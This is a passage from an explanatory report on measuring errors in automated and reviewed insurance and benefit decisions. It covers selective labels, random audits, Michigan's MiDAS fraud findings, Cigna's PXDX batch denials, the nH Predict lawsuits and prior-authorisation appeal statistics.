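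De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest treating the workers' judgment as correct for types of call they almost always dismiss. This made little difference in the real data, because workers dismissed few calls that consistently. The method also assumes that consistent experts are right and don't share a misconception. It doesn't suit unflagged insurance claims, because nobody has judged them. If reviewers never open small physiotherapy claims, that consistency comes from the flagging rules and isn't evidence that the claims are correct.

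A model trained on selected cases can rank the remaining cases worse than guessing would. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from a heart tracing whether a patient would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The outcome was known only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones.

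This is probably because doctors order the test for a patient with a normal tracing only if something else worries them, such as severe chest pain. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore look like a sign of danger. The researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients, serious heart events within 30 days, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare exactly. But models trained on types of heart attack that are visible in the tracing still scored 0.680 to 0.709, which supports this explanation.

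The same thing could happen with claims. If examiners open ordinary-looking claims only after a suspicious phone call, many of those they open will be wrong. A model that has no record of the calls may then overestimate the risk of ordinary-looking claims in general.

### Random audits, reviewer differences and bounds

Random audits require the weakest assumptions about the unexamined cases. Every decision must have a known chance of selection, the file must contain enough information to determine the right decision, and the department must correct for errors that auditors miss.

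Random audits work well alongside flags. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on checking data that AI has labelled, recommends that a person read every record the AI marks as positive or ambiguous, every record that conflicts with another data field, and a random sample of the rest. Small samples can be inconclusive. In one test, a pilot of 400 records contained only four overlooked cases, too few for the paper's method to produce a conclusive result.

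Rare errors also weaken the guarantee of the method by Gibbs and colleagues, which moves a review threshold in response to audit results. The guarantee depends on how many errors have occurred, not on how many decisions the software has made. With random checks of one in 200 decisions and a step size of 0.01, 6,000 errors must occur before the method guarantees a result within 5 percentage points of the target. The department has about 122 errors a day outside medical denials, so reaching that number would take 49 working days, even if it updated the threshold after every decision.

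Differences between reviewers can reveal some errors without a separate audit. Suppose the department randomly assigns 2,000 claims to each of two examiners and lets them choose which to open. One opens 200 and finds 12 errors, while the other opens 40 and finds 6. Because random assignment makes the two sets of claims similar on average, the second examiner probably missed at least 6 errors in the claims they left unopened. This assumes the examiners are equally good at recognising errors, and with such small numbers the difference could be luck. The comparison also can't reveal errors in the kinds of claims that neither examiner would open.

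A randomised trial can compare two ways of reviewing even when the total number of errors is unknown. Suppose reviewers with an AI tool correct 120 wrong decisions in one random half of the claims, and reviewers without it correct 90 in the other half. Both halves should contain about the same number of errors, so about 30 fewer remain in the first half. D'Amour explains a similar result by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who studied bail decisions. Their result assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on who or what made it, and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's outcome. The claims example also assumes that the recorded corrections are right.

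**Bounds** give the lowest and highest error rates that fit the evidence and a stated assumption. If the department assumes nothing about the 9,280 unflagged decisions it doesn't audit each day, anywhere from none to all of them could be wrong. If it assumes that unflagged decisions are wrong no more often than flagged ones, at most 1,866 of all 9,330 unflagged decisions are wrong. That range is still too wide to be useful, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on further assumptions.

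Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe a similar choice in comparing the accuracy and fairness of algorithms. Without assumptions about how cases were selected, the evidence supports a range of results. To get a single result, an analyst must assume that among people with the same recorded characteristics, those with known outcomes are no different from the rest, and that every type of person has some chance of a known outcome. The first assumption would fail if examiners selected cases partly because of suspicious phone calls they didn't record.

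Bounds can be narrow when two decision-makers mostly agree. If loan officers refused 200 of 1,000 applicants and a proposed system would accept only 40 of those 200, then those 40 are the only applicants accepted by the system whose outcomes are unknown. According to D'Amour, a trial with two groups of officers can narrow the bounds further, because each group may approve some applicants whom the other would refuse.

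### The invented department's tally

The tally below shows an average day at the invented department. It assumes that the catch rate is 70 percent and that 10 percent of the proposed medical denials are wrong, double the rate in the earlier example about override rates. The 88 wrong unflagged decisions consist of 42 payments and about 46 administrative denials.

| Group | Decisions | Full reviews | Wrong | Corrected | Left standing |
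|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical denials | 500 | 500 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Flagged cases | 170 | 170 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| Unflagged cases | 9,330 | 50 | 88 | fewer than 1 | 88 |
| Total | 10,000 | 720 | 172 | 59 | 113 |

Reviewers examine 7.2 percent of decisions and correct 34 percent of the errors. Outside medical denials, flags select 34 of the 122 errors (28 percent), and reviewers correct about 20 percent of the 122. The 113 uncorrected errors include 15 wrong medical denials that a clinician read and approved, and 88 unflagged errors, almost none of which reviewers examined.

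A real department would have to estimate most of the figures in this table. If clinicians correct 35 wrong denials a day and catch 70 percent of errors, there were about 50 to begin with and 15 remain. The number of unflagged errors is much less certain. Over 20 days, auditors would find about 7 errors in 1,000 audits. Corrected for the catch rate, that is consistent with about 40 to 190 wrong decisions a day, so the total left uncorrected could be roughly 65 to 215.

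The next table shows how the result changes with different uses of reviewers' time. The assumed error rate is 20 percent for flagged cases, except for the 50 added when audits stop, which have a rate of 10 percent because they rank lower.

| Change | Flagged reviews / audits | Catch rate | Wrong medical denials left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 / 50 | 70% | 15 | 113 |
| Move 100 reviews from flags to audits | 70 / 150 | 70% | 15 | 126 |
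| Stop the audits and review more flagged cases | 220 / 0 | 70% | 15 | 110 |
| Raise the catch rate at no cost in time | 170 / 50 | 90% | 5 | 96 |
| Catch every error at no cost in time | 170 / 50 | 100% | 0 | 88 |
| Hide recommendations, at 12 minutes a review | 50 / 50 | 80% | 10 | 124 |

If the department stopped the audits, it would correct three more errors a day but would no longer have a current estimate of the 88 that escape its flags. Moving 100 reviews to audits would leave 13 more errors uncorrected each day and narrow the 20-day margin of error from about 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points. The added precision alone may not justify the additional errors.

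Extra audits are easier to justify if they reveal a fault that the department can fix. Suppose the outdated physiotherapy limit causes 20 of the wrong administrative denials each day, and auditors need three examples to recognise the pattern. They would need about 40 working days at 50 audits a day, but only 13 or 14 at 150. Fixing the limit 26 days earlier would prevent about 530 wrong denials, while the reduced flag reviews would let through about 180 additional errors during the search. After the fix, the department could move the reviews back to flagged cases.

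Even perfect reviewers would leave 88 errors a day because they never see most unflagged decisions. Hiding recommendations would increase total daily errors from 113 to 124 because each review takes longer, but it would reduce wrong medical denials from 15 to 10. A department that gives more weight to refused treatment could reasonably prefer that result.

An error count also doesn't show how much harm the errors do. If a wrong payment costs $100 and a wrong administrative denial costs $3,000, as in the earlier ranking example, the 42 wrong payments cost $4,200 a day and the 46 wrong denials cost $138,000. The count leaves out harmful delays, since they can occur even when the decision is right.

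### Michigan's unemployment fraud cases

A later review reversed most of the unappealed fraud findings that Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made with automated software. The agency introduced the software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in October 2013 to process benefit claims and detect fraud. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS worked.

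MiDAS compared benefit payments with wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, the software divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 early in a quarter, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $500 every week. The software flagged such cases and sent the claimant a questionnaire, sometimes years after the benefits had ended.

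The software recorded intentional fraud if the claimant didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, or if the claimant denied giving false information on purpose but chose "I needed the money" as an explanation. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. An individual file could look normal, with reported wages, benefits in the same quarter and no reply from the claimant.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later re-examined the findings that nobody had appealed. It reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

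| Original decision | Cases re-examined | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The higher figure of 93 percent that people often quote comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, which FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported. The agency had resolved only 4,955 other cases through appeals, about 7 percent of the total, so most of the wrong findings had gone uncontested.

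A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. According to the court, examiners also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply. The reversal rates therefore show how often the agency could not support an accusation of fraud, not how often it had paid the right amount.

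The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much investigators helped either, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and the line between automated and human decisions was unclear. In the court case, the agency estimated that only about 14.8 percent of all the findings might have come from what the plaintiffs in an earlier lawsuit called "auto-adjudication", but its published review attributes 64 percent of the re-examined cases to the computer program.

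Staff involvement was also a weak safeguard because staff could decide cases with the same "logic trees" as the software. In an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency said it had reviewed 14,454 cases that had some staff involvement and reversed 47.5 percent. In 72 percent of those reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, and a person who applied that rule carefully would have repeated the software's mistake.

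A random audit could have exposed the problem early. If 70 percent of fraud findings were unsupported, a sample of 50 findings would have contained about 35 unsupported ones. But the auditors would have needed to check each finding for evidence of intent and of wages in the weeks concerned. Auditors who checked only whether the software had followed its rules might have approved nearly all 50.

The delay harmed the people accused. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency still seized his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it declared its findings void and returned the money. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

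The agency reviewed only cases in which it had already found fraud, so its review could not show how much fraud MiDAS had missed or how many honest claims the system had delayed. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the system also flagged "non-monetary issues", which could delay or invalidate claims.

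## What happened in health insurance: batch denials, appeals and outside audits

Most public evidence on how American health insurers review denials comes from leaked documents, lawsuits, appeal statistics and a few government audits. The best-known leak came from Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PXDX system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal records and interviews with former staff.

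### Cigna's batch denials

PXDX is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures and the diagnoses it accepted as a reason for each. When a clinic billed Cigna after treating a patient, software checked the procedure and diagnosis against the list. If they matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sent it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

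Many states require a doctor to review medical denials. Former staff said Cigna's doctors met this requirement by signing denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 of them. The table compares the time Cigna's doctors spent per claim with the ten minutes that a full review takes in the invented department.

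| | At 1.2 seconds each | At 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,000 denials | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
| One doctor's 121,000 denials | 40 hours | 20,200 hours |

A doctor who reviews claims for 6 hours a day works about 240 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 208 doctors to spend ten minutes on every denial. At that pace, the busiest doctor would have needed more than 13 years to review their own denials. A simple blood test may not need ten minutes, but even at two minutes per denial, Cigna would have needed about 42 doctors doing nothing else.

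Cigna used the system because reviewing claims was expensive. Normally a nurse screened a claim before a medical director reviewed it, and former executives said processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the list cost no more than that. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, said it had been cheaper to pay such bills than to review them.

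A 2014 presentation about one nerve test shows how the system made small claims worth denying. Cigna was paying for every one of these tests without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If an ordinary denial cost $200 to process, denying those claims the old way would have cost about $3.6 million, more than it saved. Batch signing removed almost all of that processing cost. The officials expected "a negative customer experience" and higher bills for some patients, but Cigna added the test.

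Cigna could have checked the list by fully reviewing 300 randomly chosen nerve test denials. At $300 each, the reviews would have cost $90,000, less than 4 percent of the expected annual saving. If 10 percent of the denials had been wrong, the sample would have measured that rate to within about 3.4 percentage points. ProPublica doesn't mention any such audit, and we can't tell from its figures how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A fast denial can be correct if the list is good and the clinic has entered the right codes, but a doctor who doesn't open the file can't tell when the list is wrong for a particular patient.

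### One patient's appeal

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D. The test confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. The medical director who signed the denial letter rejected about 60,000 claims in one month.

Van Terheyden appealed, but a different Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a patient would normally need the test to document one. Van Terheyden then requested an external review. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

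Cigna estimated in one document that 5 percent of people would appeal a PXDX denial. For 300,000 denials, that would mean 15,000 appeals and 285,000 uncontested denials. In Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), patients suing Cigna claim that it knew only about 0.2 percent of policyholders would appeal. That figure comes from 2021 data on plans sold through the Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplaces, the government-run exchanges for individual insurance. Cigna's own estimate is better evidence of what the company expected, but it doesn't show how many people actually appealed.

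### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the ProPublica report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. It also said that the system speeds up payment for routine tests and that it can't deny anyone care, because the patient has already had the treatment. In a later statement quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), Cigna added that most patients pay nothing extra even when it denies a claim, and that PXDX uses neither AI nor an algorithm. It called the process an industry standard similar to one that CMS uses for Medicare.

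A denied bill usually does less harm than refused treatment, and comparing codes against a list is not machine learning, but neither point shows whether a doctor reviewed the denial. The comparison with Medicare is also weaker than it sounds. According to ProPublica, Medicare automatically stops payment on wrongly coded claims, but it does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.

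Muney defended the system more directly. He said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, including some for unneeded or harmful care, and that hiring many more doctors to read them would make medicine more expensive. This is a fair argument for automating the decision if the list is accurate, but a poor one for having a doctor sign the result, since the signature suggests to the patient that a doctor considered the case.

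Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, narrowed the case considerably. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that the company sends a separate letter with every PXDX denial and that three of the six plaintiffs had not received one. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PXDX but offered no evidence, so Judge Dale Drozd accepted that PXDX had not processed those three people's claims. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits but let them amend those claims.

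The judge let the other plaintiffs continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Their plan documents said that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors control PXDX. The judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He ruled only on which claims could go forward if the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and did not decide whether they were true or whether any particular denial was wrong.

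In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PXDX is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The admission matters more than the label because software that proposes a medical denial for a doctor to confirm can produce wrong denials whether it uses a neural network or a list.

The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two named plaintiffs in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other Cigna members. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second proposed class action over PXDX is under way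 in Connecticut, and the two cases share documents and witnesses.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

The disputes over nH Predict concern care that patients are still receiving. The tool compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group. UnitedHealth and Humana, the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, have both used the tool.

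The families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that the nH Predict tool overrode doctors' decisions and ended coverage too early, which forced families to pay for care themselves (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth has said that the tool helps staff and families plan care and does not make coverage decisions. Both descriptions could be partly true. If a clinician must justify keeping a patient longer than the tool predicted, the prediction can affect the decision without formally making it. STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which would have left little room for judgment.

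The plaintiffs also alleged that the tool had a 90 percent error rate, and many news reports repeated the figure. It is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, so the figure can't be used as the error rate for all denials, and it doesn't measure how accurate the tool's predictions were.

A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. NFP, a benefits consultancy, says the report found that claims software contributed to a surge in such denials. The timing is consistent with this, but changes in coverage criteria or staff could also have raised the rate, and a higher rate alone doesn't show that the additional denials were wrong.

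As of September 2026, no court had ruled on whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. In February 2025 the Minnesota judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed breach-of-contract claims to continue, according to Midpage's summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The contract claims depend on the plan documents. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that UnitedHealth's plan materials said clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the court let the plaintiffs seek evidence of how the company actually made them.

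Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that a magistrate judge in March 2026 granted all or part of the plaintiffs' requests for six of seven categories of documents. The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) links the experts' evidence to class certification, so a trial was still some way off.

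Humana members filed a similar lawsuit in Kentucky in December 2023. Humana said at the time that only physicians make its adverse coverage decisions. In May 2025, Georgetown Law's litigation tracker listed the case as still in briefing, but its status may have changed by late 2026.

The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases both depend largely on whether the insurers broke a promise that doctors or other clinicians would make coverage decisions. A court could rule for the plaintiffs on that question without estimating how many denials were wrong, and an insurer could avoid similar lawsuits by changing the wording of its plans.

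### What appeals can show

Appeals are the largest public source of evidence about wrong denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of the ones appealed.

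| Denials in 2024 | Approximate number | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Appealed and upheld | 91,000 | 2.2% |
| Never appealed | 3,630,000 | 88.5% |

The share of denials that were wrong is unknown, because nobody re-examined the 3.6 million denials in the last row. Even if every overturned denial was wrong and every upheld one was right, that share could be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent. Critics of insurers often cite the 80.7 percent as if four in five denials were wrong, and insurers can point out that appeals overturned only 9.3 percent of denials, but neither percentage is the error rate.

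Appealed denials are not representative of all denials, because strong cases and determined doctors are overrepresented, while patients who are very ill or can afford to pay for care themselves may not appeal. This is another form of selective labels, except that here patients and doctors choose which cases are reviewed.

A denial may also be overturned because of documents that the insurer first saw on appeal. The patient still waited, and the insurer could perhaps have asked for the documents sooner, but reading the original file more carefully would not have helped.

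The following invented example shows how little we can learn from the appeal figures. Two insurers each issue 1,000 denials. A denial is "wrong" if it was wrong given the information the insurer had at the time.

| Per 1,000 denials | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 700 |
| Wrong denials appealed | 75 | 95 |
| Correct denials appealed | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong denials overturned | 73 | 90 |
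| Correct denials overturned after new documents | 20 | 3 |
| **Total appealed** | **115** | **115** |
| **Total overturned** | **93** | **93** |
| Wrong denials left standing | 27 | 610 |

Both insurers would report that people appealed 11.5 percent of denials and won about 81 percent of the appeals, but B would leave more than twenty times as many wrong denials uncorrected. A regulator who saw only the reported figures could not tell the two insurers apart.

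Appeal rates vary a lot between insurers. In 2024 people appealed 19.9 percent of denials by CVS, which owns Aetna, but only 1.6 percent of those by Kaiser. Kaiser usually runs its own hospitals, so its doctors and insurance staff may settle many disagreements before a formal appeal. Centene overturned 95.5 percent of appealed denials, while Kaiser overturned 51 percent. Centene may have made more mistaken denials, received more appeals that supplied missing documents, or been quicker to concede.

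Traditional Medicare is an even clearer example of how the two rates can diverge. In 2022, appeals overturned 63.9 percent of the contested refusals of medical equipment and 26.3 percent of those for ambulance transport. But people appealed only 1.5 percent of the equipment refusals, compared with 19.6 percent of the ambulance refusals, so appeals reversed about 1 percent of all equipment refusals and 5 percent of all ambulance refusals.

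The denial rate is also misleading without the number of requests. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2 percent, but Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3 percent, issued about 36 per 100 members.

Appeals are still useful for finding mistakes. An insurer can read its overturned denials, separate those reversed because of new documents from those its reviewers got wrong, and look for a common cause. If many successful appeals concern the same rule, the insurer can correct it for everyone, including people who never appealed. The cases don't have to be a random sample, because the insurer is only trying to identify a fault.

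### Why the 2025 figures look different

In 2026, insurers published their approval and denial rates for 2025, under a federal rule that now requires many of them to do so each year. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the results from the largest companies. The table below includes Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Private companies run much of it.

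| Market | Ordinary requests denied | Urgent requests denied | Appealed denials overturned (ordinary requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 10% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 12% | 47% |
| ACA Marketplace | 18% | 16% | 43% |

KFF calculated its 2025 figures for Medicare Advantage differently from its earlier ones. The apparent rise in the denial rate from 7.7 to 12 percent, and the apparent fall in the success rate of appeals, therefore do not necessarily mean that insurers became much stricter.

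The 2024 figures count requests across all Medicare Advantage insurers. The 2025 figures cover six large companies with 69 percent of members. Those companies did not have to publish the number of requests, so KFF averaged their percentages by membership. Weighting by membership instead of requests can change the result considerably. In 2025 UnitedHealth denied 17 percent of ordinary requests and Elevance denied 5 percent. If the two had equal membership, the average by membership would be 11 percent. If UnitedHealth also received one request per member and Elevance received three, as in 2024, the share of requests denied would be 8 percent.

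Weighting by membership also affects the appeal figures. Kaiser overturned 40 percent of its appealed denials in 2025. If its members still rarely appealed, Kaiser would have little effect on a rate based on the number of appeals, but it has much more effect on an average weighted by membership. The 2025 appeal figures also leave out urgent requests, and some companies may have combined internal appeals with external reviews. CMS clarified only in early 2026 that companies should combine them.

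The denial rate may have risen, since UnitedHealth's own figure went from 12.8 percent of all requests to 17 percent of ordinary ones, but the two averages can't show by how much. The share of all 2025 denials that the insurers overturned also can't be calculated without the number of denials and appeals. A company that reports 0 percent of appeals approved may have rejected every appeal or received none.

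Medicare Advantage is also difficult to compare with other markets because an independent reviewer automatically receives every case in which the insurer upholds its own denial. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may make insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. The 67 percent for Medicare Advantage, compared with 43 percent for the ACA Marketplace, could therefore reflect more careful review of appeals rather than worse first decisions.

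The insurers reported a median response time of about a day for ordinary requests, much shorter than the deadline of about two weeks that applied in 2025. But half of the requests took longer than the median, and insurers did not have to publish how many missed the deadline. The harmful delays that reviewers should look for could all be in that slower half.

CMS has proposed requiring insurers to publish the number of requests, denials and appeals. This would solve only part of the problem, because the rule would not require separate figures for each type of service. Massachusetts collected such figures from insurers in a special examination in 2025, and later banned prior authorisation for several services, including some that insurers nearly always approved. Detailed data thus helped the state remove the need for some decisions, which also saves reviewers' time. No public data on prior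 authorisation exist for plans that private employers fund themselves.

### The inspector general's random samples

The inspector general avoided the main weakness of appeals by sampling denials whether or not anyone had appealed them. For a report published in April 2022, the office drew a stratified random sample of denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. The sample contained 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received. Coding experts examined the case files and doctors examined the medical records.

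The office estimated that 13 percent of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. Of the denied payment requests, 18 percent met both Medicare's coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. The margins of error would have been about 4 and 5 percentage points if these had been simple random samples, but the true margins depend on how the samples were stratified.

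The 13 percent is compatible with the roughly 80 percent of appeals that succeed, because 13 percent is an estimate for all denials, while the appeal figure covers only the small group that patients and doctors chose to appeal. If the same 13 percent rate applied to the 4.1 million denials in 2024, about 530,000 would have been wrong. That is more than the 380,000 that insurers overturned, some of which were probably correct until new documents arrived.

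The auditors also learned why the denials were wrong, which appeal rates don't show. Some insurers had applied clinical criteria that aren't in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others had asked for more documents although the auditors found the existing records sufficient. Wrong payment denials often happened because staff overlooked a document during manual review or because the insurer had not programmed or updated its software correctly, and these human and software errors needed different remedies.

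An audit of this kind takes little time. At ten minutes per file, 500 reviews would take 83 hours, less than the 100 hours Cigna's doctors spent signing 300,000 denials. The inspector general's experts probably needed much longer for each file, but even at two hours each, the total would be 1,000 hours, or about eight months' work for one reviewer in the invented department.

The results cover only one week in 2019, before insurers adopted many of their current AI tools. Since 2024, federal rules have forbidden Medicare Advantage plans to apply stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare, which should prevent one of the main causes of the errors. The error rate today could be lower for that reason, or higher if new software makes different mistakes. The sample included an average of only about 17 authorisation denials per insurer, too few to compare the 15 insurers. Because the auditors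 sampled only denials, they could not estimate how often insurers wrongly approved care.

The inspector general published a related report on Medicaid in 2023. It found that 115 Medicaid managed care plans had refused about one in eight authorisation requests in 2019, and that twelve of the plans had each refused more than a quarter. Unlike the earlier report, it did not re-examine a sample of files, so it can't show how many refusals were wrong. It also found that most state Medicaid agencies did not routinely check a sample of the plans' denials. States therefore often had no evidence to tell whether a plan with a high denial rate was strict, careless or faced with many poor requests.

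### Automatic payment in motor and property insurance

In motor and property insurance, the decisions that nobody reviews are usually payments. A driver sends photographs of a damaged bumper, software estimates the repair cost, and the insurer pays small claims immediately. Lemonade, an American home insurer, announced that in December 2016 its software had paid a claim for a stolen coat in three seconds. The company later said that it does not let software reject claims automatically.

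The economics resemble Cigna's before it added the nerve test to its list. Suppose an insurer spends $60 to have someone examine a $400 claim (the figures are invented). If one such claim in 20 is false and the examiner catches every false one, each examination saves $20 on average, so the insurer loses less money by paying every claim without review. It might review only the claims scored as more than 15 percent likely to be false, because above that point the expected saving exceeds the $60 cost.

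As in health insurance, nobody appeals an overpayment, so the insurer has to look for these errors itself. Insurers call the money they lose through avoidable overpayment "claims leakage", and many have staff re-examine samples of closed claims to measure it. Random selection also matters, because people who file false claims can learn which amounts and descriptions pass without review.

Automatic payment can also harm customers when the amount is too low. If the photographs don't show a bent frame behind the bumper, the software may offer $600 for a $2,000 repair. A garage that repairs the car will discover the damage and ask the insurer for the difference, but if the customer takes the cash and doesn't repair the car, nobody may ever find out. An insurer that tests its estimates only against garage bills will miss some of its underpayments, and one that audits only for leakage may not look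 for them at all. The audit should include cash settlements and count both overpayments and underpayments, perhaps by having an independent engineer inspect a random sample of the cars before their owners accept an offer.
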